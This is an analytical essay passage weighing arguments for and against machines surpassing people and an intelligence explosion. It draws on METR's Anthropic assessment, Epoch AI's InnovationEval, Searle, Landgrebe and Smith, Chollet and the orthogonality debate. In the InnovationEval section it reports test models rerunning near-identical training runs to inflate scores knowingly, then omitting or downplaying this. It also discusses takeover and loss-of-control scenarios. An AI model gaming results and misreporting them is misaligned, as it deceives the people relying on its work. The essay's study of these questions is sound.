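- Computers face physical limits, such as how small a transistor can be.
- Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance.

The last reason draws partly on chess programs, whose ratings rose at a fairly steady rate while their computing power grew exponentially. Whether that counts as slow progress depends on the unit. Chess uses Elo ratings, on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 60 Elo points. As computing power grows exponentially, the rating grows only linearly, but every 60 Elo points multiply the expected ratio of scores by about 1.4, so that ratio grows exponentially too. Thorstad's chess evidence therefore depends on the choice of scale, as do the graphs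 it is meant to correct, and neither the rating nor the ratio is obviously the right scale for intelligence.

His point about ideas is harder to dismiss, because one can count researchers. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining it takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They accept that AI research is probably getting harder too, but reply that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. They estimate that effective compute, or computing power multiplied by software efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it takes about 15 months to be able to run 18 times as many artificial researchers.

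Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether the number of artificial researchers grows faster than the work each improvement requires. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software takes a year, and that twice as many artificial researchers can then run on the same chips. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third under seven. If that pattern continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so that fact alone doesn't show whether progress will speed up or slow down.

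Extra researchers also help only with thinking. They still have to run experiments, many of which need scarce chips or are limited by the speed of physical processes. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They say that growth in finite natural systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, slowing long before a singularity.

Thorstad's case is strong against the claim that an intelligence explosion is already established, but much weaker against the more modest claim that machines will surpass people. A machine could improve at a slowing rate and still pass us, since there is no special reason for progress to stop at the human level.

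### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides direct evidence, gathered by outsiders, on whether AI speeds up AI research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing roughly 15 employees and reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

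Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

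"Twice as fast" compares the points gained per year in two periods. The comparison works only if every point is the same size, which an index of this kind only assumes. If a point near the top stands for less useful ability than a point lower down, real progress has accelerated less than the index has, and if it stands for more, progress has accelerated more. METR had further evidence that could help settle this, but Anthropic removed most of what the team found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that even those who saw this evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

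An explosion also requires the speed to keep rising, so a one-off doubling does not qualify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models rule out this interpretation. METR observed no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have been the most useful part for testing Thorstad's objections.

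Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI has roughly doubled progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold for doubled progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

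### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates in three stages how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

Progress in effective compute comes from more computing power and better software. If software used to supply half of that progress and computing power still grows at the old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If software supplied two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

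Software research needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of that work, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the work.

Researchers make the easiest improvements first, and faster research uses them up sooner. Cotra guesses that AI now has to speed researchers up about tenfold, and staff at Anthropic informally report a speedup of about 12 times. If AI's help keeps growing, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

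The calculation is useful because each stage is open to challenge. Effective compute also has a natural zero and equal units, so doubling it has a definite meaning. But like Kurzweil's figures for computing power, it measures what goes into a system, and how it translates into intelligence remains uncertain. Genewein and colleagues say that if each equal gain in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in effective compute gives only linear growth in ability. Ability would grow exponentially if it rose in proportion to effective compute. The last stage of Cotra's calculation also gives some support to Thorstad, since AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the doubled pace.

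A tenfold speed-up in research requires AI to do, or greatly speed up, at least nine tenths of researchers' work. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at their old pace, research could speed up at most fivefold. The speed-up therefore depends partly on which parts of research AI can do alone.

### Can models invent a training method?

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for improving an already trained language model. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced the technique or had access to the internet. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, worth thousands of dollars.

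On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain. But it made training considerably slower, and after adjusting for that, the part that counted achieved 15 percent. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repetitions only in passing, and Sol left them out.

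Epoch AI also tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique from memory, but still did not match it. Fable 5.1 tried to use the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with new ones.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on them. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

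These results fit METR's better than they may seem to. AI can make researchers much faster by writing code and running experiments while people choose what to try. Whether AI can also make those choices depends partly on how developers train it. According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America, reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer but is harder to use where success takes a long time to confirm, as with a new research direction.

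The tests are small, with one invention in the first and two papers in the second, and companies have stronger models in-house. They show what some agents could not do by mid-2026 and are poor evidence about 2027, but they are evidence against the claim that Good's machine already exists. METR measured people and machines improving machines together, with people still supplying much of the judgement.

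### A continuum with people somewhere below the top

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) makes the most direct use of a formal definition. It places systems on a continuum based on universal intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, AIXI is at the top, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies between them. To count as ASI, a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with future technology they could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

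Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the scale is "not literal". The scale does establish that scores above ours are possible, because AIXI has the highest possible score and people don't choose their actions as AIXI would. But it doesn't establish how far above us a machine that somebody could build might score. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly increasing amounts of computation for each further gain in intelligence. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance on this scale would rise steeply for anyone who relied on brute force.

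The expectation that AI will not stop near the human level rests instead on machines' advantages over people. Like Kurzweil, Genewein and colleagues point to machines' speed, memory and ability to copy what they have learned, and they add that these advantages grow with computing power. They argue that even if each copy were only as able as one person, millions of fast copies working together could outperform large human organisations. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts whole groups of machines.

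This is a good argument, but two of the advantages it relies on, speed and copying, barely affect a system's universal intelligence score. Faster thinking raises the score only if it leads to better choices. Copies raise it only if the examiner treats the whole group as one agent. Even then, a single system could gain as much if it had enough time and memory to work through every copy's thoughts in turn. Speed and copying matter in the real world because systems face deadlines and competitors, which the measure leaves out.

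The forecast therefore rests on empirical premises. Some are well supported, including that programs can be copied and that computers already work faster than people at many tasks. Others are open, such as whether large groups of similar machines cooperate well enough to benefit from their numbers. Effective compute grows each year by factors of about 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from software. Multiplied together, these give roughly tenfold annual growth, which would become ten-billion-fold if it continued for a decade. Genewein and colleagues describe what would follow if these trends held, but leave open whether they will.

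They also list things that could slow progress, including shortages of data, money and energy, and deliberate limits that governments or companies might impose. One possible obstacle is that models trained mostly on human writing may be confined to human concepts. For example, they think it highly improbable that a model trained only on the knowledge available before Newton could work its way to general relativity. Judging by the proofs that AI found in 2026, any such limit leaves a lot of room for discovery within existing fields.

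The evaluation problem, as Genewein and colleagues call it, is that a self-improving machine needs a way to tell which changes make it better at tasks in general, including tasks no person can do. In chess, winning is a sufficient test, and a computer can check a formal proof. For other tasks, they know of no method that is general, fast and reliable above the human level. Without one, a self-improving system might raise its score but get no better, as Sol and Fable 5 did in Epoch AI's test.

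## Do any definitions count against machines surpassing people?

Good included engineering skill in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which made part of his argument true without any evidence. Some critics, conversely, define intelligence in a way that excludes machines. Others add a claim about the world, for example that nobody can model a complex system well enough. A claim like that, if true, could limit what machines will do, but a definition can't.

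### Intelligence relative to an observer

The American philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in 1999. His objection starts from a distinction between *observer-independent* things, such as mountains and molecules, which exist whatever anybody thinks of them, and *observer-relative* things, such as money and marriage, which exist only where people treat certain paper as money or certain couples as married.

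Searle holds that a person's intelligence is observer-independent. He says he is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes that the dog lacks, and he uses them to solve problems. A pocket calculator has no mental processes. Its designers arranged its circuits so that people could read the voltages as numbers, and it is therefore intelligent only relative to its users.

To show that the same is true of Deep Blue, Searle imagines a man who doesn't know chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that, unknown to him, stand for chess positions, and the book tells him which symbols to pass back. If the book is good enough, he wins, yet he understands nothing about chess. Searle concludes that a computer doesn't understand chess merely by running a chess program.

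Philosophers still dispute whether the man and his book together understand chess, but a forecast of what machines will do doesn't depend on the answer, because the man wins either way. Searle assumes, for the sake of argument, that computers will do everything Kurzweil predicts, and he accepts that a chess machine is "more intelligent" than Kasparov in the observer-relative sense that it gets better results. Optimisation power, universal intelligence and scores on ARC all measure what a system does, so his argument affects only what to call the thing they measure.

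Searle also doesn't rule out machines that are intelligent in his own sense. He sees no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of something other than neurons, as long as it has the brain's power to cause consciousness, just as an artificial heart has to pump blood. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) says the real question is how much of the brain's biochemistry is essential to causing consciousness. No definition can answer that question, which is one for biologists.

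### From unreal motives to no danger

Searle went further in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He denied that superintelligent computers might rise up and kill us, arguing that they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He said that malice has to be real to threaten us, and that it can't be real without consciousness.

This conclusion needs a further premise, that a machine without real motives won't act as if it had them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, points out that Searle gave up this premise by admitting that a computer could in principle duplicate all of a brain's outward behaviour. Häggström uses "z-desires" (*z* for zombie) for whatever functions as desires in an unconscious machine. For example, a chess program that learns by playing against itself may come to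 favour positions with both rooks on the same file. It then moves its rooks there, although no programmer told it to, and it would make the same moves whether it had a desire or a z-desire.

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard similarly replies that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) gives the example of the firm Knight Capital, whose faulty trading software made millions of unintended decisions in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost $440 million, without any malice.

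That example is awkward for Searle because money is one of his own examples of something observer-relative. In a passage that New Savanna quotes, he calls facts about money objective even though they depend on human agreement. Knight Capital's loss was real, and machine intelligence can also have real effects even if it is observer-relative.

Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, agreed with Searle that digital systems can't think. But in a letter to The New York Review of Books, he observed that machines outperform us at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". Searle's distinction may matter a great deal for how we should treat machines, since a conscious machine's welfare might count morally, but it gives no reason to expect machines to lose to people.

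### A stronger definition

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that Hutter's definition of intelligence is too weak to capture even an insect's. The definition covers only environments that a computer could simulate, and nobody has written a program that captures everything a bee meets on its way to a flower.

Their own definition comes from the philosopher Max Scheler. A living organism behaves intelligently when it responds suitably to a situation that is new to it and to its species, and does so suddenly, without trial and error. Taken literally, the words "living organism" exclude machines straight away. But Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also offer an argument from mathematics:

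1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

Premise 2 relies on the idea that complex systems are *non-ergodic*. In an ergodic process, what happens to one case over a long time matches the average over all cases. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5 percent a round, so $100 becomes about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a typical player wins half the rounds and loses half, which leaves about 50 cents. The average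 is so much higher because a few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money.

Machine learning has a related difficulty. Its theory guarantees good results only if the situations a system meets later come from the same distribution as its training data. If the world keeps changing, a system that did very well in training may do badly afterwards.

### Does a machine need the model?

A system may still succeed without a guarantee. People also learn from the past and act in a changing world without guaranteed results. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately "without any preparation". But evolution and childhood have given the human brain a great deal of preparation, so Landgrebe and Smith still need to show why a machine's preparation could never be good enough.

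Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs part of Landgrebe and Smith's case as the "Coping Argument", which says that people cope with complex systems that no computer can model adequately, so people's brains aren't computers. Simon objects that "cope" is ambiguous. People don't cope if that means doing as well as they would with an adequate model, and if it means something less, a computer may also cope without one. Landgrebe and Smith agree that this version fails, but say that it isn't their argument.

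The same ambiguity affects their own step 4. To surpass people, a machine has to get better results than people do, but it needn't reproduce their behaviour. A weather model that forecasts rain correctly 80 percent of the time beats a farmer who is right 70 percent of the time, even though it only partially models the atmosphere, which is a complex system.

Some opponents argue that a computer could simulate a brain, relying on a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is only a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody could measure. This is a strong reply to anyone who plans to copy a brain particle by particle. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation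 would follow only one possible course of events and couldn't predict an open world, but the same is true of a living brain, which they call intelligent.

They accept that the brain is physical, and they don't claim that its behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew the right equations. Their case therefore depends on the factual premise that nobody will ever obtain a good enough model. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they show at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one.

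### The prediction about new situations

Landgrebe and Smith make a prediction that we can check. If examiners keep renewing their tests with material withheld from training, they expect machines to fail, because machines can't handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes.)

Landgrebe and Smith have good reasons to distrust some existing scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair software, and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026. But they concede that a flawed test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is missing.

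Taken literally, their prediction has already failed. In autumn 2026, AI found new proofs that can't have been in its training material. GPT-6 Astra also mastered private games without being told the rules. Even in everyday use, most long sentences that people type are new, and language models answer them.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics and small games are *logic systems*, their term for systems whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. On this view, the real test would be something like looking after children in a playground. Machines are weaker at such open-ended work, which is a reason to doubt that they have already surpassed people in everything, but it is poor evidence that the weakness is permanent. And if critics reclassify each task as a logic system once a machine has mastered it, the thesis becomes true by definition and no longer predicts anything.

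### No free lunch

Chollet's essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), written two years before he proposed his measure, argues that all intelligence is specialised, so that an octopus's intelligence is suited to living as an octopus and a person's to living as a person. He supports this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no method beats random guessing when its results are averaged over all possible problems.

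An example with three coin tosses shows why the theorem is true. If all eight possible sequences count equally, then after two heads, a third head is as common as a tail. No rule for predicting the third toss from the first two can be right more than half the time on average. The same holds after a thousand heads, if all sequences of 1,001 tosses count equally.

Yudkowsky's answer, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), is that we don't live in a world like that. In ours, a coin that has come up heads a thousand times will probably do so again. A general method can exploit such regularities without knowing in advance which ones it will find. His example is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next toss this probability of heads:

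P(heads) = (M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for instance, it gives heads 5/6. Its results can be compared with those of a forecaster who always says 50 percent, using the penalty of −log₂ *p* bits per toss:

| Result of 100 tosses | Always 50 percent | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 100 bits | 103 bits |
| 90 heads, 10 tails | 100 bits | 51 bits |
| 10 heads, 90 tails | 100 bits | 51 bits |

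The rule loses 3 bits if the coin is balanced and saves 49 if it is strongly biased in either direction. Averaged over all possible sequences, it does slightly worse than the 50 percent forecaster, as we would expect from the theorem. But almost all of those sequences have no pattern.

A person is more general than Laplace's rule. After seeing heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, a person can soon predict the next toss from the pattern, while the rule only gives heads a probability of about a third. People aren't absolutely general either, because they would be helpless in a universe where the past was no guide to the future. But they can work on the Moon because the same laws of physics hold there, whereas an octopus can't get there.

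Yudkowsky is right that the theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence in a world with structure. Aaronson calls the theorem trivial and says that citing it to argue for limits on AI is "not a promising sign". But pointing to the world's structure doesn't provide a single scale of intelligence, because it leaves open which structures count for more.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) offer a newer version of Chollet's claim in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. One of them, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, had already publicly rejected the idea of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind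 accused him of confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis thinks brains are extremely general and could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time and memory, people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. That is true, but being unable to learn most functions is hardly a weakness that matters for useful tasks. For example, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules that answer yes or no to each of 1,024 possible inputs, and almost none of them has a description much shorter than the full list of answers.

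They conclude that AI should specialise in order to exceed people at anything important that people can do, which is also the opposite of what one might expect from Chollet's premise. If human intelligence is narrow, it should be easier for a machine to surpass.

### Body, culture and surroundings

Chollet's other argument is that intelligence lies partly outside the brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't acquire language properly, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional control over the world. He infers that a better brain alone would achieve little, because its body, culture and surroundings would hold it back. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly separates an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools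 and other aids.

Chollet accepts that machines may surpass individual people, writing that "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI". But he denies that such a machine could then improve itself far beyond everyone else.

In its reply, MIRI asks why the same reasoning doesn't show that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and even the cleverest don't build rockets, but that doesn't imply that people would never reach the Moon. People's brains all have much the same design, so we can infer little from the small differences between them about what a very different design could do.

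Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. Human players had built up knowledge of Go over many generations, and no one could have reinvented it alone and beaten the masters. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the masters after three days of playing against itself. This refutes the claim that an individual system can never overtake what a whole culture has learned. It doesn't show that a machine could do the same in medicine. AlphaGo Zero could practise without any contact with the world because the complete rules of Go fit into a short program, but a new drug has to be tried on patients.

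Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but says the amount need not be large. An AI might, for example, learn to control an octopus's body in three days rather than thirty years. Only experiments can show how much experience it needs.

Language models confirm part of Chollet's view, since they got most of their knowledge from human writing. But they took in a large part of our culture during training and now use our tools, so culture helps them as well as us.

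His claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI research has held up less well. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that faster thinking does speed up research. Yudkowsky guessed that making researchers a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fifty times, because their experiments would still take time and computing power. Both men therefore expect a machine's surroundings to slow it down, but they disagree about how much, and calling intelligence "situational" can't settle that. Yudkowsky points out that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, whatever we call the difference.

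### One word in two premises

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They accuse the usual argument for danger from superintelligence of using the word "intelligence" in two senses. In outline, that argument says:

1. AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. (Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*.)
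3. So a superintelligent machine might pursue a goal that is disastrous for us, and we couldn't stop it.

Müller and Cannon argue that premise 1 needs *general* intelligence, the full range of human abilities, including the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. Premise 2 needs only *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it has general intelligence, it can ask whether turning the world into paperclips makes sense, and it may give up the goal. If it has only instrumental intelligence, it lacks an ability that people have, so we can't assume that it would outwit us at everything. Müller and Cannon conclude that one of the premises fails on either reading.

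They are right that an argument must use one meaning throughout, and some versions do switch between the two. One reply is that instrumental intelligence can itself be general, in that it can work in every field. The scenario that MIRI attributes to Bostrom requires only that a machine becomes very good at planning and scientific prediction. This is close to Yudkowsky's efficient cross-domain optimisation, which doesn't require evaluating goals. Planning also includes dropping intermediate aims that no longer serve the final one, so such a machine needn't be rigid or easy to fool.

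Another reply is that a machine could question its goal without giving it up, just as a smoker can follow every argument against smoking and carry on. The machine would need some standard by which to reject the goal, and if its only standard were the number of paperclips, it would keep making them. Müller and Cannon could answer that really understanding reasons would change what the machine wants. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether this is true of people, and including it in the definition of general intelligence wouldn't make it true of machines.

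Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explains how this can happen when a system optimises some quantities, since it often pushes those left out of its objective to extremes. For example, a program that plans deliveries purely for speed may send lorries past a school as children are leaving, because its objective doesn't include their safety. More skill at planning would let it find faster routes without correcting that omission.

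People still disagree about whether a machine that never questions its goals could defeat humans who try to stop it. Chess engines already beat people within the rules of a game, but their opponents can't change the rules or switch the engine off. Outside games, the answer depends on how much of human resourcefulness comes from rethinking our aims rather than finding better ways to achieve them, and we can't learn that from any definition of intelligence.
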